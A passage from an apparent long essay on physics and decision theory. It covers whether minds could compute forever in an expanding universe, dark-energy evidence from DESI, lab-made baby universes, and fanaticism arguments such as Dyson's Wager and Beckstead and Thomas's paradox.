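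The range from 1/3 to 1/2 applies only to a mind that sleeps more as it gets colder. A mind that never slept could in theory use any value of a above 1/2 and up to 1, because its rate of thought would fall as t⁻ᵃ and its power use as t⁻²ᵃ. However, it would soon be unable to shed its heat.

Dyson estimates that a society as complex as humanity would need a total of 6 × 10³⁰ joules to survive indefinitely, which the Sun gives off in a few hours. The energy in a galaxy would support a society 10²⁴ times as complex.

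### A universe that stops cooling

In early 1998, two teams of astronomers announced that exploding stars seemed to be racing away from Earth under some unknown repulsion (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026). The expansion of the universe was speeding up. About a year later, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this acceleration ruled out Dyson's scheme.

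Their main objection is that the temperature has a floor. If dark energy is constant, every observer has a horizon at a fixed distance, and the horizon gives off very faint radiation at a fixed temperature. A radiator in space warms or cools until it matches that temperature. A mind could use a refrigerator to get colder, but running it would use more energy than the cold would save. It can't get usable energy from the radiation either, because cooling something for the radiation to warm takes more energy than the warming gives back.

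The energy a thought requires is proportional to temperature, so if the temperature can't fall below some minimum, neither can the energy per thought. Dyson's own arithmetic then gives a finite amount of thought. At 2.67 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, one moment of thought for a society as complex as humanity takes about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. The 6 × 10³⁰ joules that were supposed to last forever would power at most about 10⁵⁰ such moments, each of which would feel like a second. Though that is an enormous amount of experience, an agent with unbounded utility would regard it as infinitely worse than the endless experience Dyson proposed.

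Krauss and Starkman have further objections that don't depend on dark energy. They argue that a hibernating mind needs an alarm clock, which also uses energy and, if it has a limited number of parts, will eventually break with nobody awake to repair it. The mind itself could break in the same way. They also calculate that a civilisation would receive only a finite number of particles of light from the Big Bang's afterglow over all future time. After the last one, it would no longer be in thermal contact with its surroundings, as the kinds of computing that use the least energy require.

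Collecting more energy over time wouldn't help. Matter thins out as space expands, so to maintain its rate of energy collection a civilisation would need mining machines that each swept up matter from a volume growing at least in proportion to time. Gravity has the longest useful range of any force, but beyond some distance the expansion always overcomes it. Krauss and Starkman conclude that the total energy a civilisation can collect is finite in any expanding universe. This is compatible with Dyson's scheme, which assumed a finite store from the start, but it means that an agent can't fall back on an infinite store if the scheme fails.

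Their most general argument concerns quantum states. A finite system confined to a fixed volume has discrete energy levels. Once its thermal energy is far below the smallest gap between levels, the system can't absorb or emit energy, and it freezes. Also, if it sheds heat with every computation, it has to end each one on a lower level than it started, and it has only finitely many levels below it.

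Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, accepts this argument for digital life, which stores information in discrete states, but he thinks analog life, which uses continuous quantities, can escape it. His example is the cloud of dust grains, which stores information in the grains' positions and movements. As the cloud expands and cools, its grains slow down, which reduces the number of states available to each, but they also have more room, which increases the number by more. Overall, the number of states per grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size, so the cloud never freezes.

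This is a good answer to the argument about energy gaps. It may also help with memory, which worried Dyson in 1979 because a fixed number of atoms can hold only a limited number of digital records. He suggested that an immortal civilisation could store information in the angle between two stars, which it could measure to more digits as the stars moved apart. A mind that lived forever with a finite memory would eventually have to repeat itself. An agent that wanted new knowledge would object to that, though one that counted happy moments might not.

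However, even an analog cloud can't get below the temperature floor. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites a 2004 statement by Dyson himself as support for the claim that the scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. The two sides therefore seem to agree about the floor.

### Waiting for the cold

A civilisation could also use the cold without trying to last forever. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that it could save its energy until the universe is as cold as it will ever get, and do its computing then. Erasing a bit at that temperature takes about 10³⁰ times less energy than at today's background temperature. For an agent that values computation, waiting would be as good as discovering 10³⁰ times as much energy. By their figures, the mass of the Earth used then would power more computation than the whole observable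 universe used now.

They offer this as a possible reason astronomers see no aliens. Older civilisations may have claimed their territory long ago and gone dormant until the universe cools. The proposal needs no new physics, and the wait is only about 1.4 trillion years.

The full gain would be very hard to get, because a computer heats itself. Sandberg and colleagues consider a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that has to use up its ordinary matter within 10³³ years, before its protons decay. It would run at 7.6 millionths of a kelvin, where erasure takes about 360,000 times less energy than at the sky's current temperature. At a hundred-millionth of a kelvin, erasure would take about 270 million times less energy, but the job would take 6 × 10⁴⁴ years. Close to the minimum temperature, the civilisation would have to pause for 100 quadrillion years after each erasure to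 shed the heat.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that a civilisation has no reason to wait for the universe to cool. Both sides accept the formula kT ln 2 and the temperature floor, but they disagree about where the entropy from an erasure has to go.

Sandberg and colleagues assume that the entropy from erasing bits goes into the background radiation, so T in Landauer's formula is the temperature of the sky. Bennett and colleagues point out that the entropy can go into anything that isn't yet as disordered as it could be, and the universe is full of such things. For example, an engine running between a hot object and a cold one can power erasures until they reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends on how far the objects were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky.

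An agent can compute now without using up something that would be worth far more later, as an example based on their formula shows. Suppose the agent has one joule in a battery and a large, perfectly insulated tank at 300 kelvin. It can save the joule until the sky reaches its minimum temperature and then erase 3.9 × 10⁵² bits. Or it can use the joule now to erase 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits and put the waste heat in the tank. Once the sky is cold, an engine running between the warm tank and the sky can use that heat to erase 3.9 × 10⁵² bits minus the 3.5 × 10²⁰ already erased, so the total is exactly the same either way.

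The agent loses out only if it lets the heat escape into today's sky. It can then erase at most 3.9 × 10²² bits with the joule, and has nothing left for later. So the cold does bring an enormous gain in this model, but the agent can compute in the meantime without giving it up. It has a reason to wait only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought that matter to a single temperature. Even then, it could build an empty box, trap some background radiation inside, and use the box as a new place to put entropy.

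Sandberg confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly, and their correction looks right. It also changes what an agent should do. The agent should capture stars early, because they constantly radiate heat into the sky, and even lukewarm, inert matter is worth taking because the sky will get colder. Sandberg and colleagues also expected a civilisation to expand early, but they thought it would then go dormant.

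Neither side has a full model of the far future. Bennett and colleagues leave out how the background radiation thins as space expands, and they say that the gain from the cold may disappear in a more realistic treatment. They also note that if photons had a mass, even one far too small for any experiment to have detected, it would start to matter at these temperatures. An unknown detail of physics could therefore eliminate most of the gain or increase it.

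### Is dark energy fading?

The temperature floor exists only if dark energy stays constant. The best evidence that it doesn't comes from the DESI galaxy survey, whose maps show how fast the universe was expanding at different times. Analysts usually describe dark energy with the formula

w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where w is its pressure divided by its energy density and a is the size of the universe relative to today. A constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

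*Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) compares how strongly successive results have favoured changing dark energy over a constant, in sigma. All of them include the Big Bang's afterglow, and most add one of three collections of supernovae:

| Supernovae added | DESI's first release (2024) | DESI's second release (2025) | After recalibration of the supernovae |
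|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Pantheon+ | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Union | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Dark Energy Survey | 3.9 | 4.2 | 3.3 |

Noise alone would produce the strongest result, 4.2 sigma, about once in 37,000 tries, and a 3.3 sigma result about once in 1,000. But the recalibration also brought the three supernova collections into close agreement, which makes it less likely that a fault in one of them is causing the signal.

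*ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026), which puts the updated figure at 3.2 to 3.4 sigma, still finds the evidence convincing. That seems too strong for a result below the usual standard of 5 sigma. Testing the same idea every time new data come out also gives noise more chances to look like a discovery. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) calculates that keeping the overall risk of a false alarm at 5% requires 1.96 sigma for a single test, but 2.58 sigma for each of five tests. The DESI results exceed 2.58 sigma, though a 5% risk of a false alarm is a much weaker standard than 5 sigma.

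Lea (2026), in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovae and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, reports that a new catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae also favours changing dark energy. According to Quanta Magazine, the final results of the Dark Energy Survey, released in November 2026, don't quite fit the standard theory either. DESI has now recorded the light of 47 million galaxies and quasars, up from 14 million in its second release, so its next results should be much more informative.

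Even a 5 sigma result wouldn't establish whether Dyson's scheme could work, because the scheme depends on what happens when a is enormously greater than 1. All the galaxies in the survey show the universe as it was when a was less than 1, and the formula for w can't be relied on so far beyond that range. If w₀ and wₐ were both −0.8, for example, w would pass −1/3 when the universe was about 1.6 times its present size and then keep rising forever, which is hard to take literally.

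If dark energy faded, the benefit to his scheme would depend on where the fading stopped. At a hundredth of the present density, the floor would drop to a tenth of its present level, because it is proportional to the square root of the density. A finite store of energy would then support ten times as much thought, which is still a finite amount.

If dark energy faded towards zero and never levelled off, the universe would have no minimum temperature. The horizon's temperature is proportional to the expansion rate, which would then fall roughly as 1/t. Dyson's mind cools much more slowly, as t⁻³ᐟ⁸, so it would always be warmer than its surroundings and could always radiate its heat away. This only requires w to stay above −1 by some fixed margin. Removing the distance limit on the reachable universe is harder, because w would have to stay above −1/3, but Dyson's scheme doesn't require that,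 since it needs only a finite store of energy.

Sandberg and colleagues point out that with constant dark energy, faint radiation from the horizon keeps everything in thermal contact with its surroundings forever. Without a temperature floor, that radiation would die away, and Krauss and Starkman's worry about losing thermal contact would return. The other objections would remain, since the alarm clock would still break and protons might still decay.

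Schilling describes the remaining possibility, that the universe stops expanding and collapses, as remote. For Dyson it would be the worst outcome. In a collapsing universe the background gets hotter, so a mind has to run hotter and faster to stay above its temperature. Dyson calculated that the mind would need infinite energy and could still think only a finite amount before the end.

Endless cooling is plausible, with a probability far higher than the 10⁻²⁰ that Salamon gave to wormholes. The whole scheme is much less likely to work, because it also needs stable protons, a mind that can live in a dust cloud and a way around the alarm clock problem. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) observes that life cannot last forever in most models of the universe's future, with or without dark energy.

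### A forecast that keeps changing

When Dyson gave the 1978 lectures that became his paper, astronomers didn't know whether the universe would expand forever or collapse. He preferred endless expansion, and admitted that the preference was philosophical. Later forecasts favored endless expansion too, as Prospect's *The science of eternity* recounts, and the payoff from his scheme looked unlimited. The discovery in 1998 that the expansion is accelerating made the payoff finite. Since 2024, DESI's results have made an unlimited payoff somewhat more credible again, although the evidence that dark energy is changing looks weaker than it did in 2025, now that the supernova data have been recalibrated.

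The astronomers who did this work were mapping galaxies and measuring exploding stars, and hardly any of them were looking for a way to compute forever. An agent that wanted endless computation would therefore do well to fund ordinary telescopes before anything more exotic, because telescopes can show which schemes might work, long before anyone has to build them. A donor considering funding research on Dyson's idea is in a similar position.

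The agent's utility function determines how much the changing forecasts should matter. Suppose its credence in endless cooling falls from 50% to 1%. If its utility is bounded, the scheme loses most of its appeal. If it treats endless thought as an infinite payoff, the expected value is still infinite, so the lower credence gives it no reason to stop. At most, it might switch to another way to get the same payoff.

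Dyson and his critics both considered such routes. Dyson wondered whether, if the universe turned out to be collapsing, intelligent life could move enough energy around to break it open, so that part of it kept expanding. He didn't know whether this was possible, but he noted that there would be about ten billion years to look into it. Krauss and Starkman argue that life can't last forever in any universe, but they mention one hope that their argument doesn't cover, that someone might learn to make new universes.

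## Making new universes in a laboratory

Krauss and Starkman left open the hope that an agent could get around the known energy budget by making a new universe with its own store of energy, instead of stretching a finite one. Since the 1980s, a handful of physicists have studied how someone might do this with a few kilograms of matter. They start from inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded exponentially for a tiny fraction of a second. Andrei Linde (1991) points out in *Hard Art of the Universe Creation* that without inflation, the maker would have to supply at least as many particles as the observable universe contains. Inflation would let a speck of the right material produce nearly everything itself.

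### A bubble that grows on the inside

The right material for making a universe is false vacuum. Empty space can hold energy, and its lowest-energy state is called the true vacuum. A false vacuum holds more energy but can't easily lose it, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. Alan Guth describes it in *Can A Man-Made Universe Be Achieved by Quantum Tunneling* as a state whose energy density can fall only through a very slow phase transition.

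Like constant dark energy, false vacuum doesn't thin out as space expands, so a region that doubles in volume contains twice the energy. The gravitational field's negative energy grows to match, so the total needn't change. False vacuum also has a large negative pressure, which makes its gravity repulsive, and a big enough region of it expands exponentially. Eventually it decays, and its energy turns into hot particles.

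The laboratory would survive the creation of a new universe. McCabe (2018), in *How to create a universe*, explains that nobody outside would see the bubble grow, because its surroundings have a higher pressure. The bubble grows by creating new space, connected to the old space by a narrow throat, or wormhole. From outside, the throat looks like a tiny black hole. The throat soon pinches shut and the black hole evaporates, leaving the new region as a separate "baby" universe.

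*From Black Holes to Baby Universes*, a review by Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman (2018), gives the usual figures, based on an energy scale of 10¹⁴ GeV, which is typical of theories that unify three of the four fundamental forces. (One GeV is roughly the energy in the mass of a proton.) At that scale, the initial bubble has a radius of about 10⁻²⁴ centimetres and a mass of about 10 kilograms. The world generates the energy equivalent of that mass as electricity in about three days. The difficulty is reaching the required density, around 10⁶⁰ times that of an atomic nucleus.

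Linde's estimate for the same kind of theory is closer to 100 kilograms. The required mass is inversely proportional to the square of the energy scale, because a denser false vacuum can inflate from a smaller bubble. Near 10¹⁹ GeV, where known physics stops working, a few hundred-thousandths of a gram would be enough.

### The missing singularity

A bubble inflates only if it is bigger than a critical size. Space inside such a bubble expands so fast that even a flash of light sent inward from a spherical surface spreads over a growing area. The same light converges when traced back in time. In classical physics, gravity focuses light rays and never spreads them apart, so the light traced backward keeps converging until it reaches a singularity, where the equations break down.

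Farhi and Guth (1987), in *An Obstacle to Creating a Universe in the Laboratory*, used this reasoning to show that any spherical bubble that outgrows the critical size must have come from a singularity. A black hole's singularity can't be used, because it lies in the future of whatever falls in, and the maker needs one in the past. McCabe quotes Guth's remark that "there do not appear to be any singularities available today".

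The proof assumes that light rays never meet negative energy. That holds in almost all classical theories of matter, but quantum effects can violate it.

In *Starting inflation in asymptotically flat spacetimes*, Brady, Baumgarte and Clough (2026) used classical physics to simulate what happens once a bubble exists. They placed a patch of inflationary energy in otherwise flat, empty space. Patches wider than about 2.5 times the natural length scale of inflation kept inflating, and a throat formed that would eventually pinch off a baby universe. Smaller patches collapsed into black holes. But the simulated patches started out expanding, and Brady and colleagues note that a contracting one would always fail unless something violated the energy condition. They were studying how inflation could have begun in the early universe, where a patch might happen to be expanding, whereas a laboratory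 would have to start the expansion itself.

### Tunnelling to a larger bubble

A bubble below the critical size needs no singularity, but it reaches a maximum radius and then collapses. Farhi, Guth and Guven (1990), in *Is it possible to create a universe in the laboratory by quantum tunneling?*, asked whether quantum mechanics could prevent the collapse. In quantum tunnelling, a particle sometimes gets through a barrier that it lacks the energy to climb. The small bubble might likewise turn into a larger one of the same mass, already past the critical size. Gott and Li (1997), in *Can the Universe Create Itself?*, compare the resulting shape to a doorknob, with the new universe as the knob and the wormhole as the neck.

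Gott and Li give the probability from the 1990 paper, at a typical unification scale, as

P = 10^(−10¹⁸).

Written as a decimal, this number has about a billion billion zeros before the first nonzero digit. As a rough check, the exponent is of the order of π times the square of the bubble's radius in Planck lengths (1.6 × 10⁻³³ centimetres, the scale at which space should show quantum effects). A radius of 10⁻²⁴ centimetres is about 6 × 10⁸ Planck lengths, which again gives an exponent of about 10¹⁸.

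The exponent falls with the fourth power of the energy scale, so the result depends heavily on which scale the maker can reach. Scaling up from the figures for 10¹⁴ GeV gives roughly:

| Energy scale | Mass of bubble | Chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ GeV | 10 kilograms | 10^(−10¹⁸) |
| 10¹⁶ GeV | 1 gram | 10^(−10¹⁰) |
| 10¹⁷ GeV | 10 milligrams | 10^(−10⁶) |
| 10¹⁸ GeV | 0.1 milligrams | 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |

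At the lowest scale, repeating the attempt is useless. A black hole of 10 kilograms evaporates in about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Suppose an agent could recover all its energy and immediately try again. If the agent turned the whole mass of the reachable universe into bubbles of this mass and kept going for 10¹⁰⁰ years, it would make fewer than 10¹⁷³ attempts, which would remove at most 173 of the billion billion zeros in the odds against success.

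### Is the probability right?

Farhi, Guth and Guven acknowledged a gap in their tunnelling calculation. They needed a geometry that leads from the small bubble to the large one, but they could construct only a "pseudo-manifold", which covers some points more than once, and had to count some volumes as negative (Ansoldi and Guendelman, 2006, *Solitons as Key Parts to Produce a Universe in the Laboratory*). The real bubble may also lose its shape. According to *Dynamics and instability of false vacuum bubbles*, small irregularities grow as the bubble expands, and a bubble that starts small enough becomes badly misshapen before it could tunnel. Nobody knows whether a misshapen bubble could tunnel.

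Linde raises a more practical doubt, about how to make even the small bubble. The only method he knows is to heat a region until it changes phase. In realistic models the heat then contains far more energy than the false vacuum, so the bubble won't behave like the cold one in the calculation. He takes a different approach and estimates the chance that random fluctuations in a heated field happen to add up to a region large enough to inflate. In one of his models, the best achievable chance is about

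P = e^(−π² / λ^(3/4)),

where λ measures how strongly the field interacts with itself, and the number in the exponent is uncertain by a modest factor. If λ is 1, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. If λ is 0.01, it is about 10⁻¹³⁶. The first figure is less encouraging than it looks, because it requires a temperature of around 10³² kelvin. Linde also warns that these may be upper limits, since the region might start expanding before the fluctuations had finished building it.

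Susskind (2021), in *Three Impossible Theories*, argues that the 1990 probability is far too high. Someone caught inside the bubble would go from a universe whose horizon has an entropy of about 10¹²⁰ to a much smaller inflating region with far less entropy. Under the second law of thermodynamics, such a drop has a probability of only around e^(−10¹²⁰), whereas the 1990 probability doesn't depend on the size of the outside universe. So either the tunnelling calculation is wrong or the second law doesn't apply in this way. Susskind assumes that everything within a cosmic horizon behaves as an isolated quantum system, which he acknowledges is less well supported than the corresponding principle for black holes.

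Other calculations give higher probabilities. *Impacts of wormholes on false vacuum bubble tunneling* (2023) finds that an existing wormhole would raise the tunnelling rate. *Creation of an inflationary universe out of a black hole* (2016) argues that near an evaporating black hole the process might not be suppressed at all, because the huge number of possible final states makes up for the extremely low probability of each one. Susskind also weighs probabilities by counting states, so the disagreement is partly about which states to count.

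The 1990 figure of 10^(−10¹⁸) is far above Sandberg and Manheim's minimum for meaningful probabilities, e^(−10¹²³), so the minimum doesn't rule it out. Susskind's figure is also above the minimum, though relatively close to it.

An agent shouldn't simply use any of these numbers as its own probability of success. The figure of 10^(−10¹⁸) holds only if the calculation is right and no better method is available. If the agent gives even a one-in-a-trillion credence to some easier method, that credence is far larger than the tunnelling probability.

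### Monopoles

The leading candidate for an easier method uses solitons, lumps in a field that hold themselves together. One kind is the magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with a north or south magnetic pole but not both. Ansoldi and Guendelman review proposals to make a monopole inflate by adding charge or mass to it. Two monopoles below the critical magnetic charge might merge into one above it. Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed in 2006 to drop a shell of matter onto a single monopole to raise the monopole's mass past the critical value.

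Sakai's method doesn't require tunnelling. It gets around the 1987 result through the unusual geometry of a black hole with a magnetic charge. As McCabe explains, the inflating region still has a singularity in its past, but that singularity lies in the experimenter's future, so the experimenter doesn't have to find one beforehand.

However, nobody has ever found a monopole. Inflation would have spread them so thinly that the observable universe might contain only one, and making a new one takes far more energy than any accelerator can provide. Ansoldi and Guendelman also describe a way to improve on the original scheme besides using solitons. Extra fields on the bubbles' walls would hold the bubbles at a steady size and give them time to tunnel.

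Ansoldi, Merali and Guendelman list the seed and the energy among the main open problems. In some versions of string theory, gravity becomes much stronger at short distances. If one of those versions is right, which is very uncertain, accelerators planned for the coming decades might reach the required energy.

In actual experiments, physicists use clouds of ultracold atoms to imitate the decay of a false vacuum. *Bubbles in a box* (2025) deals with the problem of bubbles forming at the edges of the trap. These experiments may improve the theory of tunnelling, but they do not create new space.

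### What the maker would get

Linde looked for a practical benefit and found hardly any. The maker can't draw energy from the new universe, because that would violate conservation of energy. Nobody can move into it, because it is microscopic and extremely dense at first and cut off soon afterwards. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* suggests that an advanced civilisation might make a "replacement or rescue universe", but the civilisation would have to stay behind.

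The maker couldn't confirm that the attempt had worked, because success and failure both look like a tiny black hole that evaporates. Ansoldi and Guendelman cite a calculation in which the birth of a baby universe changes the radiation from the black hole. Measuring that change might suggest that a universe had formed, but the maker would learn nothing about what it went on to contain.

The incentive therefore depends on whether the agent's utility function counts things the agent can't reach, which rarely matters otherwise. Suppose one agent counts paperclips anywhere in existence, while another counts only those it can reach. They would behave the same way with ordinary resources. But the second agent wouldn't give up a single paperclip to make a baby universe, because it could never reach the paperclips inside. The first agent values those paperclips as much as paperclips in our own universe.

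Brian Tomasik draws a similar contrast in *lab universes creating infinite suffering*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering. He expects that a paperclip maximizer would at least consider making universes. An AI with the goals of the United States military might be indifferent to them, because it would want American dominance only in this galaxy. A developer who rewarded an AI for producing paperclips would have trouble telling which kind of agent it had become, because the developer could count only the paperclips within reach.

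### A message in the constants

The maker might have some influence over the new universe at the start. If the underlying theory allows many kinds of vacuum, each with its own particle masses and forces, the maker could choose one whose constants encode a message. Inflation can leave the laws of physics intact, but it would make writing on the bubble unreadable by stretching it until the inhabitants lived, in Linde's image, in a corner of one letter.

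The length of the message depends on how many kinds of universe are possible. A commonly quoted figure for string theory is 10⁵⁰⁰, which would allow about 1,660 bits, or 200 characters of text. That is enough for a paperclip agent to ask for paperclips, though the inhabitants would not have to make any. Gott and Li doubt that even a very advanced civilisation could control the laws that precisely.

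A message also conflicts with endless growth. Linde explains that if inflation starts at a high enough energy, it always continues somewhere and produces regions with every possible set of constants. *Cosmological Consequences of Domain Walls Biased by Quantum Gravity* (2025) describes the same outcome for baby universes that form naturally. The message would survive only if inflation started at a lower energy and didn't produce this variety. The maker may therefore have to accept a limited universe to have some control over it.

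### How large the payoff has to be

For the tunnelling method at 10¹⁴ GeV, the inequality p × V > C is easy to evaluate. An attempt uses 10 kilograms, or 10,000 paperclips at a gram each, if the agent can't recover the energy. The payoff has to be more than

V = 10⁴ × 10^(10¹⁸) paperclips.

A single universe like ours would be far too small a payoff. It could supply at most 10⁵⁶ paperclips, and only if someone there wanted to make them. Salamon's payoff of 10²⁰⁰ copies is also far too small.

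Endless inflation would be enough. In this scenario, known as eternal inflation, patches of false vacuum keep decaying into "pocket" universes like this one, but the rest expands faster than it decays. The number of pocket universes then grows exponentially forever. At 10¹⁴ GeV, the false vacuum grows by a factor of e in each direction about every 10⁻³⁴ seconds. The time t it takes for the volume to grow by a factor of 10^(10¹⁸) comes from

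e^(3t / 10⁻³⁴) = 10^(10¹⁸), so t ≈ 10⁻¹⁶ seconds.

In less time than light takes to cross a grain of dust, the new universe grows enough to offset the low probability of making it. Most pocket universes may contain no paperclips, but even if only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever contained any, the false vacuum would need less than 10⁻³⁰ seconds more to compensate. Using Susskind's probability would lengthen the wait to about 10⁷⁸ years, but the growth never ends, so it would still be enough.

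For an agent that counts paperclips anywhere, the decision depends much more on whether the inflation would be endless than on how unlikely the tunnelling is. If the inflation would be endless, the total has no finite value, and the agent needs a rule for comparing infinite outcomes, a problem discussed in the research council's case. The bounded agent with k at 10⁵⁶ avoids this problem, and at a probability of 10^(−10¹⁸) it wouldn't give up one paperclip for any number of universes.

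In the earlier model of research spending, the agent eventually had a reason to stop, because it would almost certainly have found any jackpot that existed. An agent trying to make universes has no such reason, because each attempt has the same chance of success as the last, and a second new universe could be as valuable as the first. So if one attempt is worth its cost, the next one is too.

The agent still has good reason to do research before it starts. Discovering a monopole, or a way to reach 10¹⁸ GeV, would improve its chances far more than any number of attempts at 10¹⁴ GeV, so its first large expense would probably be particle physics research.

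### If new universes are bad

Unlike the paperclip agent, a donor who counts happy lives has to care what else the new universes contain, because they would contain suffering as well. Tomasik argues that this makes creating them very bad. The starting conditions of pocket universes are random, so anything with a fixed chance above zero of happening in one, including torture and the Holocaust, would happen in infinitely many. He doesn't think happiness elsewhere would justify this, partly because he thinks creating a life of suffering is worse than failing to create a happy one. When he asked roughly 100 people online whether they would favour making universes, 62 said no and 37 said yes.

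Creating more universes multiplies the expected harm as well as the expected benefit. Suppose a donor is 60% confident that the average new universe would be worth +1 and otherwise expects it to be worth −1. Each universe then has an expected value of +0.2, and a large enough number of them offsets any probability of failure. If the donor's confidence drops to 40%, the expected value becomes −0.2, and the donor should spend as much to prevent new universes as they would have spent to create them. No experiment could show whether the average universe is good or bad, because nobody can observe the inside of a new one. With infinitely many universes, the donor would have to average plus infinity and minus infinity, which is undefined.

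Shulman, whom Tomasik quotes, replies that if there are already infinitely many universes, infinite happiness and suffering exist whatever anyone does. Making more universes could change at most the "measure" of each kind of universe, roughly the proportion of reality it makes up, and perhaps not even that. Baby universes may also be forming naturally already. *Can we live in a baby universe* (2025) considers regions of the early universe that stayed in a false vacuum after their surroundings left it, and calculates the chance that we live in one.

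Shulman's reply removes the reasons both for and against making universes. Tomasik isn't fully persuaded. He imagines a bubble over every whole number, then a second bubble over every multiple of 25. There now seem to be more bubbles, although mathematicians can match the old collection with the new one, one to one. He also points out that if the total number of universes is finite, adding more clearly adds suffering.

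Two of the physicists involved have given simpler answers to Zeeya Merali, who wrote a book on the subject. Guendelman compares people who make a universe to parents, who have children knowing their lives will include pain. The comparison is weak, because parents can look after their children, while the makers could do nothing for anyone in the new universe. Sakai agrees that society should worry about the ethics eventually, but says that any experiment is decades away. That is a fair defence of his own calculations, but it is less useful to a donor deciding whether to pay for the research that would make the experiment possible.

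A defender of universe creation could also say that most universes might be good overall, and that adding a good one always makes things better. In *The Multiverse Theodicy Meets Population Ethics*, Li and Saad challenge the second claim while discussing whether God would create every universe that is good enough. They argue that this assumption leads to a mere addition paradox, in which a series of apparently harmless additions ends with a vast number of barely worthwhile lives ranking above a smaller number of excellent ones. A donor who rejects that ranking can't assume that more universes are better, even if every one is good.

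## A donor's choice between bednets and research on endless computation

Surviving the heat death of the universe could add vast numbers of lives without anyone making a new universe, and a donor could help fund research on it today. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, asks whether funding such research would be better than saving a life.

The donor has $2,000. One charity would spend it on bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The certainty is a simplification, but the price is about right. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated at the time that saving a young child cost $3,710. The other charity studies how to compute with positronium, an electron paired with its antiparticle, which should be common in the far future. If the universe has the right structure, which is unlikely, positronium computers could run happy minds forever by a scheme like Dyson's.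 Wilkinson supposes that the donation has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the research succeed, and that success would bring infinitely many happy lives. He calls this choice Dyson's Wager.

Under expected value theory, funding the research is better than buying bednets, and would be even if the bednets saved a billion lives. Yet a donor who funds the research will almost certainly have let someone die for nothing. Wilkinson feels intuitively that choosing the research can't be right, but he argues that the ways of avoiding that conclusion are worse.

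Fanaticism is the claim that for any probability ε above zero, and any finite value v, there is some finite value V such that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Under fanaticism, once a sure good and a tiny probability are fixed, there is some payoff large enough that a gamble with that probability of winning it is better than the sure good. Fanaticism leaves open how large that payoff must be and whether it is physically possible.

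Fanaticism implies that the research is better than the bednets, without any calculation of expected values. Let v be one life and ε be 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Then a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of some finite number of lives is better than one life for certain. The same chance of infinitely many lives is better still, so the research is better than the bednets. The last step uses stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. Hardly any decision theorists reject this principle, even among those who think it is reasonable to dislike risk.

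### A chain of good trades

Wilkinson's simplest argument for fanaticism starts with one life saved for certain. Someone offers to exchange it for a 0.999999 chance of saving 10¹⁰ lives. That seems an excellent trade. The next offer multiplies the chance by 0.999999 again and raises the number of lives enormously, and so on. The chance falls below one half after about 693,000 trades, and below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ after

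n = 100 ln 10 / (−ln 0.999999) ≈ 230 million trades.

If every trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive (if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C), then the 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance is better than the sure life. The same chain of trades works for any starting value and any final probability, so the two premises imply fanaticism.

A critic could accept only trades that cut the chance by a smaller fraction each time. If the cuts are a quarter, then a ninth, then a sixteenth and so on, the chance never falls below one half. But the critic must then refuse even a tiny further cut that would take it below one half, however large the payoff.

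*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) turns this into a general result. In its example, a devil offers a dying person a series of tickets for more years of happy life. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance of getting them by 0.1%. The person makes 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

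Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory for ranking such gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is nearly the same as fanaticism. On a timid theory, there is some point at which no increase in the payoff, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. On a non-transitive theory, every trade in a series can be an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas aren't inclined to give up transitivity, but they think their result makes it fair to take that option more seriously.

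Under expected utility theory, being timid is the same as having a ceiling on utility. The bounded paperclip agent, for example, has utility n / (n + k), with k at 10⁵⁶. If it starts with one paperclip for certain, it accepts the devil's first 59 trades and then holds a 94% chance of 10⁵⁹ paperclips. That prize would already give it slightly more than 99.9% of its utility ceiling, so it refuses the next trade because even an unlimited prize wouldn't make up for a 0.1% cut in the chance.

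### The price of a ceiling

Beckstead and Thomas show that the ceiling behind this seemingly sensible refusal leads to strange choices elsewhere. Suppose a timid donor ranks a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives at least as high as a 9.9% chance of saving any number. The first gamble is then changed so that in 99% of the cases where it pays off, it saves 10,000 lives instead of 1,000, and in the other 1% it saves 999. This is surely an improvement. Each further change multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller by one. After a thousand changes, the gamble gives a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. To keep the original ranking, the donor has to reject at least one of the changes, turning down a tenfold gain to avoid a loss of one life that is 99 times less likely.

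Ceilings on utility also cause trouble at ordinary probabilities. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life would bring someone extremely close to the ceiling. A coin toss gives them 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If they were offered 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads in exchange for one more second of misery on tails, they might well refuse, because the extra years would add almost nothing to their utility.

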